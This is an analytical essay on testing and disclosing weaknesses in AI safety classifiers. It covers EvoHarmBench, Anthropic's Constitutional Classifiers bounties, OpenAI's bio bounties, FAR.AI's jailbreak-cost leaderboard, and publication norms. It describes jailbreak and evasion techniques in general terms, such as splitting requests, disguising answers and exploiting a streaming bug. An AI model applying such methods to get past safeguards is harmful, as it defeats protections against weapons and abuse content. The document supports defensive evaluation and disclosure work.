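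EvoHarmBench avoids the worst of this problem by not counting a post as a success merely because one of its many versions got through. But the program chooses its approach to each cluster using the same posts that supply the final success rate, so it will keep some approaches that did well on 25 posts by luck. A fairer test would develop the approach on half of each cluster and measure success on the other half.

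Another model scores whether the harmful meaning survives, so its mistakes affect the success rate too. Jian and colleagues asked people to check 438 rewritten posts that got past the moderators. People recognised the harm in 83.8% of the posts that the model rated 0.5 or higher, and in 77% of those it rated lower. Because so many of the low-rated posts were still recognisably harmful, the researchers called their success rate a conservative lower bound.

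That conclusion doesn't follow, because the check drew heavily on low-rated posts, which are much rarer in the full results. If the same percentages apply to the leading models, removing the false successes cuts the rate from 80.3% to about 67%. Adding back the harmful posts that the judge overlooked could raise it to 83% at most, and only if the moderators had flagged nothing. The true rate is therefore probably between 67% and 83%, still far above the 38.4% for the original posts.

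Other model judges have done worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared several judges' verdicts with human labels on chatbots' answers to jailbreaks and found that the judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance. Many of their errors made attacks look more successful than they were. The sample included only answers that an automated judge had already marked as harmful, so difficult cases were probably more common than usual.

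A judge's errors can also distort comparisons between moderators. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two AI systems each have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both but makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. In EvoHarmBench, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had success rates of about 73%, and differences of a tenth of a point are too small to justify ranking them.

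EvoHarmBench contains no harmless posts, so it can't measure false positives. A developer also needs a test with permitted posts, such as Hu's. The results come only from Chinese platforms, and the types of rewording that work there may be less effective in other languages.

### Finding new kinds of failure

An attacker that keeps exploiting the same weakness can succeed often while teaching the developer very little. *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (Lal, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a task in which a program has to find kinds of failure that its starting examples don't contain.

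They tested programs against Perspective, using online comments labeled for five kinds of toxicity: identity attacks, insults, threats, obscenity and sexually explicit content. For each kind, they gave a program 25 toxic comments of other kinds. They counted how many of the new comments it produced were missed by Perspective, how many belonged to the absent kind, and how many did both. The table gives the results for identity attacks. WordNet is an older method that doesn't use a language model, and Discover-Adapt is the researchers' own method, which tries to produce new kinds of toxicity.

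| | Missed by Perspective | New kind | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 6.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Self-Refine | 57.2% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Polyjuice | 43.6% | 7.4% | 2.8% |
| Discover-Adapt | 21.6% | 26.0% | 5.0% |

Self-Refine was the best at getting past Perspective and the worst at finding anything new. Discover-Adapt produced the most variety but was less than half as successful as Self-Refine. No method met both conditions more than 6% of the time for any of the five kinds.

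If success and novelty were unrelated, the share of comments that met both conditions would be close to the product of the two separate rates, which is 5.6% for Discover-Adapt and 3.2% for Polyjuice. The observed shares are lower in every result that Lal and colleagues published. This suggests that comments of a new kind were slightly harder to get past Perspective than a program's other comments, though the samples are too small to estimate how much harder.

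These results are only a rough guide. The success measure counted every comment that Perspective missed, though some of those comments may no longer have been toxic. A language model also sorted the comments by kind, with an accuracy of 76% to 86% on test samples where half the comments were of the kind in question. When only 5% of comments are truly of that kind, errors at that rate can easily outnumber them.

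*DACE* (2026) trains an automated attacker and an AI model against each other, and rewards the attacker for covering many types of threat. When the researchers repeated the training with a different guard classifier as the judge, the success rate on one set of jailbreaks rose only from 6.8% to 7.4%, so the result is less likely to have depended on one judge's mistakes.

For someone repairing a classifier, variety is often more useful than a high success rate, because five misses with different causes may reveal more to repair than a hundred with the same cause. Most attackers have less use for variety because they need only one weakness that works reliably. A tester can therefore help the developer more, without helping an attacker as much, by rewarding the program for new kinds of failure and stopping once it has confirmed each one.

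### When the test is also the tool

EvoHarmBench has to produce evasive posts to count them, so it may itself be an attack tool that a spammer could deploy.

The program got past commercial models of the time, although nobody tested it against a platform's complete moderation system. It reuses one approach across many similar posts, so it would probably work on new ones, but the researchers measured success only on the posts that had shaped the approach. Running a finished copy would take some technical skill, but less than devising the rewrites by hand. As of August 2026, it would be sensible to treat a working copy as a deployable attack tool against the seven leading models. Measuring success on half of each cluster, held out while the approach is developed, would improve the test. A high success rate on those posts would also remove the main doubt about the program's value to an attacker.

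A tester could make the program safer by using a rewriter that often refuses, such as GPT-5.5. But the test would then understate what someone could do with a less cautious model. The other ways to limit misuse are to restrict who can run the program, what they can run it against, or what they publish.

The organisation that built the program could run it as a service, keeping it on its own machines and testing classifiers for developers, much as MLCommons does with its confidential prompts. Nobody else would need a copy, and the organisation could limit the number of rounds and log every query.

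The host would have to verify that each client was entitled to test the classifier. Otherwise a spammer could present a live platform's filter as his own and receive a set of posts that get past it. Identity checks and a contract would help, and running the classifier on the host's machines would help more, but some developers would refuse to hand over their model. The host would also hold records of the weaknesses in every client's classifier, so a single leak could harm many platforms. Developers who submitted repeatedly could overfit their classifiers to this one program, as they can to a held-out set.

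**Restriction to surrogates.** EvoHarmBench gives unusually direct evidence of how much protection a surrogate offers. Jian and colleagues took posts that the program had rewritten against one leading model and sent them to two others.

| | Original posts missed | Success rate, rewrites developed on another model | Success rate, rewrites developed on this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 49–53% | 73.1% |
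| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 50–53% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 53–55% | 73.0% |

A tester who used one of these models as a surrogate for another would have underestimated the success rate by about 20 points. Restricting testers to a surrogate would not have provided much safety either, since about half of the rewritten posts still evaded the other model. The models already missed many of the original posts, which accounts for much of that success. Rewriting against a surrogate raised the miss rate by 14 to 21 points over the originals, while rewriting against the target itself raised it by 36 to 41.

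The three models followed the same moderation instructions, so they probably resemble each other more than a home-made surrogate resembles a platform's classifier. An attacker would probably gain less from a less similar surrogate, and the tester would learn less about the live system.

Reporting only aggregate success rates gives readers of the publication nothing to copy, but the program still exists and could be misused if it leaked.

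Aggregate rates are also difficult to check. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies of jailbreaks often define their success rates ambiguously, and that correcting a faulty comparison later usually requires detailed logs. A tester can prevent some of these problems by publishing the number of attempts, the rule for counting a success, the name of the rewriting model and the judge's error rates against human labels. None of these details gives an attacker a post that evades the classifier. Jian and colleagues published most of these details and plan to restrict access to the program. The item-by-item log is more dangerous because it identifies every post that got through, but an auditor could inspect it on the tester's premises.

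A developer who can test a private copy has little reason to use a surrogate. The safest useful arrangement is probably for the developer or a trusted host to run the program on that copy, keep the log secure, and publish the aggregate rates and how they were counted. Outside researchers who can't get the developer's cooperation may have to use a surrogate, and they should present the result as a rate for the surrogate alone. In either case, the tester can often stop well before the twelfth round. EvoHarmBench's success rates rose fastest in the early rounds and then levelled off, so a shorter test would reveal most of the weakness and give the program less time to refine a method.

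## Vetted testers, bounties and the cost of a bypass

An automated attacker such as EvoHarmBench's uses the methods its builders gave it, while a person can drop a method that isn't working or notice that the grading is easier to fool than the classifier. Companies that guard AI models against the worst kinds of misuse therefore pay skilled outsiders to attack the models under agreed rules. Testers mainly look for a universal jailbreak, a single reusable method that gets a model to answer most harmful requests in a domain. The rules have to make the search worth a tester's time without leaving anyone with a collection of dangerous answers.

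### Anthropic's first bounty

Anthropic built guard classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one classifier that reads the user's prompt and another that reads the answer. The second updates its score with every token (a word or part of a word) and, if the score crosses a threshold, cuts the answer off while it is still being streamed to the user.

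The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic used language models to write training examples for each item, then translated the examples, reworded them and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. When a new threat appears, developers can extend the list and generate more examples.

Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because someone without training would need detailed, correct answers at many steps to make such a weapon, and could not spot a wrong one. They recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, and invited 405 of 800 applicants based on available time, experience and ethical judgement. About 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. The testers knew how the system was built.

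Each tester looked for a single method that would get answers to ten set questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the method got answered, and paid out $95,000 in total. An answer counted if its checklist score was at least half the average for answers from a model without safeguards. Testers could usually resubmit once, after learning which of their answers had passed.

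None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers counted only answers at least as detailed as the unguarded model's, the best report had five, and the best tester had six across all their reports.

The "3,000 hours" usually quoted for this test is a conservative estimate. The team counted the periods in which each tester was using the system and calibrated the total against a survey of testers. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. At the central estimate, the payouts come to about $20 an hour, which may not have kept the best testers interested for long.

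Many of the strongest reports exploited the grading. Some testers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, while others drew out very long answers that earned checklist points because they contained so much material. One report appeared to show a universal bypass, but it relied on a software error in the service around the classifier, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. A test on a private copy of the classifier would probably have missed this error.

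### The price in refusals and computation

The system these testers attacked refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. No company could sell a chatbot that refused so often, and blocking that much traffic makes a classifier harder to get past.

Anthropic then built a more lenient version to guard against chemical weapons. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, and it increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. However, the bounty's testers never attacked this version, so the small rise in refusals was not measured on the system they tested for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

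### Opening the test to the public

In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. Participants tried to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough. The 339 people who passed at least one question together spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the test.

Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal and another to be borderline. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total, although it had advertised $30,000 in prizes.

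The two tests involved broadly similar amounts of work, so effort alone doesn't explain the different results. The public test had fewer questions, covered one type of weapon and gave instant feedback. It also drew nearly 14,000 people, most of whom never passed a question, whereas the bounty's testers were selected from 800 applicants. Any of these differences could have affected the results.

Anthropic argues that a real attacker would have a harder time, because they could check an answer only by following the instructions. It also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have watched for people who were repeatedly blocked and updated the classifiers. Both points are reasonable, but the second depends on Anthropic noticing the attack. Short tests can also miss weaknesses, since a five-day demonstration would have ended without a single success.

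Open entry carries the risk that someone will find a universal jailbreak and not report it, and vetting reduces that risk. A universal jailbreak for a live system nearly meets the working definition of a deployable attack tool, and fully meets it if an unskilled person can use it. Anthropic could not know who would find one or whether they would report it, but it limited the potential damage by confining the test to a demonstration that closed after a week.

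### A cheaper and possibly stronger system

Further testing revealed two kinds of weakness in the original design. Attackers could split a request into pieces that each looked harmless, or have the model disguise its answer so that a classifier reading only the answer didn't recognise it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request.

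This took more compute to run, so they added a first stage that uses little compute and passes only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. In the final system, this stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reuses numbers the guarded model already calculates as it writes. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

The team ran a bounty on each of four designs. A "high-risk vulnerability" was a method that got the model to answer at least six of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

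| | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost, original design = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. At the original design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of one or none. This calculation is rough because a tester's queries build on one another. The final system may well be stronger, but 1,736 hours of testing were not enough to establish that.

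The savings are much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the added compute is roughly 1% of what the guarded model uses. It also claims an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% in the first study to 0.05%. The fall is about a third when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for their version of the original design. Two of the intermediate systems refused even less.

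### Paying for a fixed set of answers

OpenAI has used a similar design for biology. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that made GPT-5.5 answer all five of the program's biosafety questions in a new conversation without triggering moderation. OpenAI invited people from a vetted list of biology red-teamers and reviewed applications from others. Entrants could test the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and had to keep their findings confidential.

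A company that pays for a bypass is buying the method, and needs the model's answers only as proof that it works. A fixed set of questions lets the company get that proof without asking for open-ended harmful output. If the prize went to the most dangerous answer, testers would earn more by drawing out worse material, and experts would have to judge each new piece of it. With fixed questions, testers have no financial reason to ask anything else, and the company can decide in advance what a successful answer must contain. It can choose questions whose answers would prove that the safeguards had failed without completing a recipe for a weapon.

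The number of questions affects how well the prize separates a universal method from a lucky one. If a method works on each question with probability q, independently of the others, it passes all n questions with probability qⁿ.

| Chance of success on each question | Passes five questions | Passes ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.8% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |

With five questions, a mediocre method passes about once in 13 attempts. Ten questions would exclude nearly all mediocre methods, but would also reject four in ten very good ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had used ten, and offered a second prize of $10,000 for a team that needed several prompts to get them all answered.

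Real questions also differ in difficulty. In Anthropic's first bounty, more than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question and four contained an answer to the hardest. One very hard question can leave a prize unclaimed even when a method works on all the others. Both companies therefore allowed smaller payments for partial success, which give testers a reason to report such methods.

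A winning method may work only on the set questions, so a company can test it on held-out ones. In a related step between bounties, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of their eight questions and gave testers the old ones, with their checklists, for practice. They also raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and shifted money towards the most universal methods, with a bonus for more detailed answers.

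Free access to a model attracts people who have no interest in testing it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculated their rates using only queries from users whom the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time. Otherwise, ordinary use would have inflated the number of attempts and made the classifiers look stronger.

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty into a standing private programme and doubled the prize to $50,000. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how many people had taken part, how long they had worked or whether anyone had won. The larger prize might mean that nobody had claimed the first one, or that OpenAI wanted more people to try. An unclaimed prize is hard to interpret without knowing how many people tried and for how long, because it could reflect strong safeguards or a lack of serious attempts.

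### A price for each model

A bounty indicates the cost of a bypass only indirectly. FAR.AI tried to measure that cost and compare it across companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, adapting most from papers, code repositories and online forums and developing a few in-house. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. None of the combinations adapted to a model's answers.

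The test used 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests and half stated a harmful purpose openly. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the goals in one domain. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight goals and then on another 24, and dropped it if it failed on more than half at either stage.

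| | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The expert's combinations worked far more often than the random ones, but mostly in the same domains. Across the models and domains where the team found weaknesses, the rank correlation between expert and random success rates was 0.93. A cheap random test can therefore show a developer which domains need attention, although it greatly understates how often a skilled person could succeed.

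Biology was an exception, because random search found no universal jailbreak there for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the team sent the same goals undisguised, Gemini's service blocked at least 97% of the biology requests before the model began to answer, and Grok's blocked more than 80%. In most other domains, both services blocked fewer than 10%. This suggests that filters in front of the models made biology harder to attack. Such filters can't be the only effective defence, because GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks on chemical and explosives topics even though its service blocked few of those requests in advance.

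FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says $58 was enough for an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok in every domain. That overstates the technical result. A jailbreak counted if it worked reliably in just one domain, and none worked reliably in biology.

### What the price includes

The $58 and $278 are averages: the total spent on testing a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. In simplified form,

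cost = price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried

Suppose a query costs 2 cents, one combination in ten passes a quick screen of 8 goals, and one in 50 proves universal in the full test of 103 goals. An attacker who screens first needs an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries per combination. Trying 50 combinations then takes 875 queries and costs $17.50. Without the screen, it would take 5,150 queries and cost $103. The researchers' full formula also adjusts for near-duplicate combinations.

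The attacker's approach affected the real estimates just as much. For Gemini 3.1 Pro in the cyber domain, the cost was $581 with screening and about $6,200 without it. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar figures. Those figures also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they exclude labour and the risk of losing an account.

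The grader also missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, according to a human check of 600 responses. If these errors were spread evenly, a combination would need to succeed on about 98% of the goals for the grader to record 75%. The true number of universal jailbreaks could therefore be much higher than the table shows. Grader error is less likely to explain the zeros, because people found no real successes among 200 randomly chosen attempts on earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

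The team also did not check whether the answers were correct. A jailbreak can make a model less capable. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, two jailbreak methods reduced Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. Timm and colleagues cite newer research that found this penalty disappearing as models improve, and they plan to measure capability in later versions of the leaderboard.

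### Publishing the cost without the prompts

A cost estimate requires only the number of attempts, their price and the results, so FAR.AI could publish one while withholding the prompts. Like an aggregate error rate, the estimate gives an attacker nothing to copy. It does identify the cheapest target, however, so someone whom Claude refuses learns which model to try next. FAR.AI reduced this risk by giving the companies an unredacted report before publication. The comparison also helps buyers and regulators, who would otherwise have to rely on each company's account of its own safeguards.

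Rohin Shah, director of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said that the results should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security. That is true, and Timm and colleagues similarly call their benchmark a minimal standard. But a wider test could only add to the jailbreaks already found. Google would have a stronger reply if it could show that the answers were of little use to an attacker, or that monitoring would have caught the attacker in time, neither of which the leaderboard measured.

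### Reading a null result

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the random combinations provide the strongest statistical evidence. By the 3 / n rule, zero successes in 1,000 independent random attempts give a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on the success rate. That limit applies only to random combinations of these 67 techniques, as this grader judged them. It doesn't cover other kinds of attack, or even the 500 expert combinations, because one person chose those rather than drawing them at random.

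The $14,200 figure comes from the same limit. If 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker would have to try about 333 on average, which the researchers calculated would cost $14,200. The same figure appears for Grok and Gemini in biology, so it reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any model. Some attackers could also succeed for less. At a success rate of 0.3%, someone who tried only 100 combinations, spending less than a third of the money, would have a 26% chance of finding a universal jailbreak.

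The leaderboard also excluded adaptive attacks because of their cost. Timm and colleagues note that these can work especially well against the strongest models, where fixed attacks tend to stall. The null results therefore don't cover the methods a determined attacker would be most likely to use against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Other testers have reportedly found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol by other means.

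Anthropic had a similar experience with its two-stage system. In 569,000 queries, the bounty's testers found no method of getting detailed enough answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme later found one, although Cunningham and colleagues report that it took substantial effort and automated tools. The same testers might not have found one even with more queries.

A null result is more convincing when the same testers or tools have succeeded against something else. FAR.AI's combinations broke Grok and Gemini hundreds of times, so a broken toolkit can't explain their failure against the other two models. A bounty could include a similar check by having its testers attack an older model with a known weakness. If they couldn't break that one either, the unclaimed prize would be weak evidence that the new model is secure.

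## What auditors publish and what they withhold

FAR.AI published the cost of breaking each model but withheld the prompts that broke it. Other auditors face similar choices because an audit produces several kinds of material, and each can go to a different audience. Calling a whole audit "open" or "closed" therefore doesn't show who can see which material.

### Six separate decisions

An auditor may have six things to release. The defaults in the last column are only starting points, and a test involving weapons would need more caution than one involving insults.

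| Material | Main use to developers and researchers | Main use to an attacker | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate results | Comparing products and versions | Choosing the weakest product | Publish |
| Description of a weakness | Deciding what to examine | Narrowing the search | Publish the type, without the steps |
| Scoring code | Checking the measurement | Sorting attempts automatically | Publish if it only counts |
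| Test items | Repeating the test | Little, without the results for each item | Publish some and hold some back |
| Successful attacks | Repairing the fault | Copying them | Give to the developer |
| Generator | Testing the repair | Producing new attacks | Keep on the tester's or a host's machines |

A list of test items and a list of item-by-item verdicts may each be safe to publish alone, but anyone who has both can find the items the classifier missed, as readers could with Hu's verdicts on public benchmarks. An auditor who publishes the items should report only total results, at least until the developer has repaired the classifier.

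Scoring code that only counts misses is harmless to publish, but a model that judges whether a rewritten post still carries its harmful meaning gives a generator the feedback it needs to improve. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a related problem with Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington built to write fake news articles. When the researchers used a detector to discard the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless they also trained the detector on many articles filtered this way. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason against making detectors freely available.

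Shevlane and Dafoe also offer a way to tell who gains from each release. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to have discovered it, a range they call the "Goldilocks zone". An original idea mainly helps skilled people who would not have thought of it. Code helps the less skilled, since an expert could write it from the paper, and a trained model's weights help people who can't afford to train one. A lone harasser would therefore get little from the description of an algorithm and a lot from a working program, while a spam business with its own programmers could use either.

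### Where recent papers drew the line

Jian and colleagues give three accounts of what they will release from EvoHarmBench. In their abstract, they promise the full benchmark data, the evaluation framework and the code. In their ethics statement, they promise only the framework, for researchers who agree to use it defensively, and say they will withhold the "raw" posts. Later in that statement, they describe a released benchmark that contains anonymised posts with expert labels. "Raw" may mean posts before anonymisation, which would explain part of the difference. Even so, a platform whose filter missed those posts can't tell from the paper whether the posts will become public.

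The ethics statement also puts the restrictions in an odd order, because the framework, which rewrites posts, is more useful to an attacker than a fixed collection of old ones. Anonymising the posts protects the people who wrote them by removing names, telephone numbers and links. It does little to protect the platforms, because a post that evades a classifier will often still evade it without the telephone number.

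*DACE* trains an attacker and a defended model against each other. It releases the defended model's weights and the training code but withholds the attacker's weights. The training also produced an archive of successful attacks. The public version keeps the structure of each attack but omits operational details, and researchers who want the full version must agree not to misuse it. Removing those details reduces the harm that the text could do by itself, but it protects less well against evasion because someone could reuse the structure for a different request.

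*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) combines four public benchmarks into a set of 1,554 requests for harmful software, without answers, for testing whether AI models refuse. Young and Moody make their labels and the code for assembling the set public, but plan to share the prompts only with "bona fide researchers" who ask. Anyone else could still download the original benchmarks, so the restriction mostly makes the prompts less convenient to get.

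Young and Moody's other two precautions mainly protect the benchmarks' owners. They give the maintainers 14 days to review the collection before anyone gets access, and they make a 30-day commitment to take down prompts if an original author asks. Two of the four benchmarks had no explicit licence, so both measures are sensible. But the review period is for the maintainers, not the companies whose models the prompts test, and a takedown doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

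*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes the general kinds of framing that worked but withholds the exact prompts, which researchers can request from its author. The author did not notify the three companies before publication, because other papers had already described those kinds of framing. These two decisions are hard to reconcile, because if the exact wording would help an attacker enough to justify withholding it, it would probably also help the companies, which learn nothing new from the general description.

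*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026), which reports flaws in public source code, leaves out a project's name and the details needed to reproduce a flaw while that flaw remains unfixed or unacknowledged. The researchers restore names and credit when the status of the disclosure allows, and they keep a record for each finding. Classifier auditors could use the same kind of record, but they would have to decide what counts as fixed, because a classifier may catch the reported posts and still miss similar ones.

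### How often researchers limit misuse

These papers all explain their choices, which may make them unusual. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) surveys 54 papers on AI agents that break into computer systems to test their security. Researchers who build these agents face the same kind of decision about releasing a tool as auditors of content-moderation classifiers do, though a program that breaks into networks can do more damage than one that gets an insult past a filter.

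Happe and Cito found that in 57% of the papers, researchers recognised that their work could be used for harm as well as for defence (dual use). Only 15% of the papers described a concrete measure against misuse, such as restricting access to the program or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Researchers released their code in 39% of the papers and printed offensive prompts without the full code in another 11%. In 7%, they withheld the code or restricted access to it, citing security. In the remaining 43%, they did not state whether the code was available.

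By contrast, 91% described a way to contain the experiment, such as running the agent in an isolated environment. That protects the laboratory and its neighbours during the test, but not the people whom someone else might attack with the finished program. In nine of the papers, the researchers also bypassed an AI model's safeguards to make it carry out attacks, and none of those papers mentioned telling the company that made the model.

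The survey's headline comparison is between the 31 papers that recognised dual use and the eight that took a concrete measure to mitigate it, a ratio of about four to one. This slightly misstates the gap because one of the eight didn't mention dual use. Of the 31 that did, seven took a concrete measure and 24 did not. Papers that released code or prompts were also more likely to recognise dual use (70%) than the rest (44%). These figures count only what the papers report, so a researcher who warned a company privately and didn't mention it would be counted as having done nothing.

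*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacking and defending language models. Of these, 51% had no discussion of ethics, 37% mentioned misuse, and none reported telling a developer about a weakness before publication. The papers most like a study of how to evade a classifier are those on adversarial attacks, in which someone alters a text so that a model misreads it. They mentioned misuse less often than papers on the other two kinds of attack in the sample.

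One reason for not reporting attacks to developers may be that many of the researchers attacked models they had trained themselves, or older ones such as BERT, where a report might seem pointless. Lent and colleagues estimate that the sample covers at least 35% of the relevant papers at the main language-processing conferences, so it is a reasonable guide to those. It doesn't cover preprints that were never peer reviewed, where the team fears that practice is worse.

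The two surveys disagree about whether researchers should withhold code. Lent and colleagues found that 36% of the papers they surveyed were effectively closed-source and considered this a failure, because other defenders would have to rebuild the attack before they could study it. Happe and Cito counted withholding code as a safeguard if the researchers did it for security. Both views are defensible, but neither survey reveals much about why code is missing when a paper gives no reason. Lent and colleagues had a separate category for broken links and empty repositories, so some of the code was probably missing because of neglect.

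### The security conferences' rules for 2026

Conferences have more power over these choices than surveys do, because they can reject papers. Happe and Cito compiled the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences. In the table, "conditional" means a rule applies only to some papers or the conference only encourages it, and a dash means Happe and Cito recorded no such rule.

| | Separate ethics section | Analysis of harms and benefits | Mitigations | Discussion of misuse | Coordinated disclosure |
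|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | – | Conditional |
| IEEE EuroS&P | – | Required | – | – | – |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | – | Conditional |
| ACM AsiaCCS | – | – | – | – | – |

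All six venues can reject a paper for not addressing ethics adequately, including AsiaCCS, whose guidance is only a sentence or two. USENIX Security has the most detailed rules. Authors must identify who could be affected, weigh the harms and explain why they went ahead. If they offer no mitigation, they must list the risks that remain.

An author could publish a working generator and satisfy that last rule just by listing the ways people might misuse it. Happe and Cito expect something similar, since authors can meet most of the rules by documenting risks without reducing them. They suggest that conferences explicitly ask about release conditions and advice for defenders. Most papers in their survey predate the 2026 rules, so the survey gives a baseline but can't show whether the rules will work.

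Classifier researchers may instead submit to machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, whose guidance the *DACE* paper reproduces. NeurIPS asks authors to put safeguards, such as usage guidelines or restricted access, on models and datasets with a high risk of misuse. Its reviewers cannot reject a paper simply for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark. A team that builds a benchmark for evading classifiers is therefore under more pressure to release its code than a team that only reports how often a classifier failed.

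### What attackers and defenders already know

Advocates of publishing everything argue that attackers already know the methods, that defenders need the details, and that secrecy lets companies sell weak products.

The first claim is partly true. All the posts that Jian and colleagues started with had already evaded a platform's moderation, so some users knew how to do it. But automated rewriting more than doubled the share that got past leading models, which suggests that the finished program was better at evasion than those users were. Attackers also differ widely in ability. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release by the most capable attackers, such as a government that can do its own research, when many others can't.

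Researchers sometimes make the related argument that a rival team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard this argument, since every team could make it about every other. They suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a plan to publish prompts that find flaws in websites. The researchers argue that this poses little concern because the prompts are unsophisticated and use well-known structures and keywords. The use of well-known material is a good reason, because attackers gain little from what they already have. The lack of sophistication is a weaker one, since a simple prompt that works is easier for an unskilled person to use than a complicated one.

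Defenders need details, but whether they need them from a public paper depends on their resources. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a company like Facebook, which has many AI researchers, may be the most likely to discover an insight independently. A small forum that downloads a free guard classifier has no such team and may hear about a weakness only if someone publishes it. The forum first needs to know the type of weakness and how often the classifier fails. It would need the successful attacks only if it meant to retrain the classifier itself.

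Secrecy can hide a weak product. Lent and colleagues note that the security profession has largely rejected "security through obscurity", or relying on attackers' ignorance, because it is hard to maintain, creates false confidence and conflicts with scientific openness. These objections are strongest against a company that conceals its error rates and weaker against an auditor who publishes the rates but withholds a generator, as long as outsiders can check the rates.

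### Skill, repair and transfer

The argument for withholding is that most potential attackers lack the skill to build a tool, classifiers take time to repair, and one attack may work on many systems.

Anyone can copy a published post that evaded the classifier, but using a published description to train an attacker takes considerable skill, although that barrier is shrinking.

The usual comparison for repair is with software, where a developer can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically, so early publication tends to help defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that many misuses of AI are harder to fix because they exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals once used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. They tentatively conclude that publication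 makes misuse worse in a significant share of AI cases, though they don't count the wider benefits of open science.

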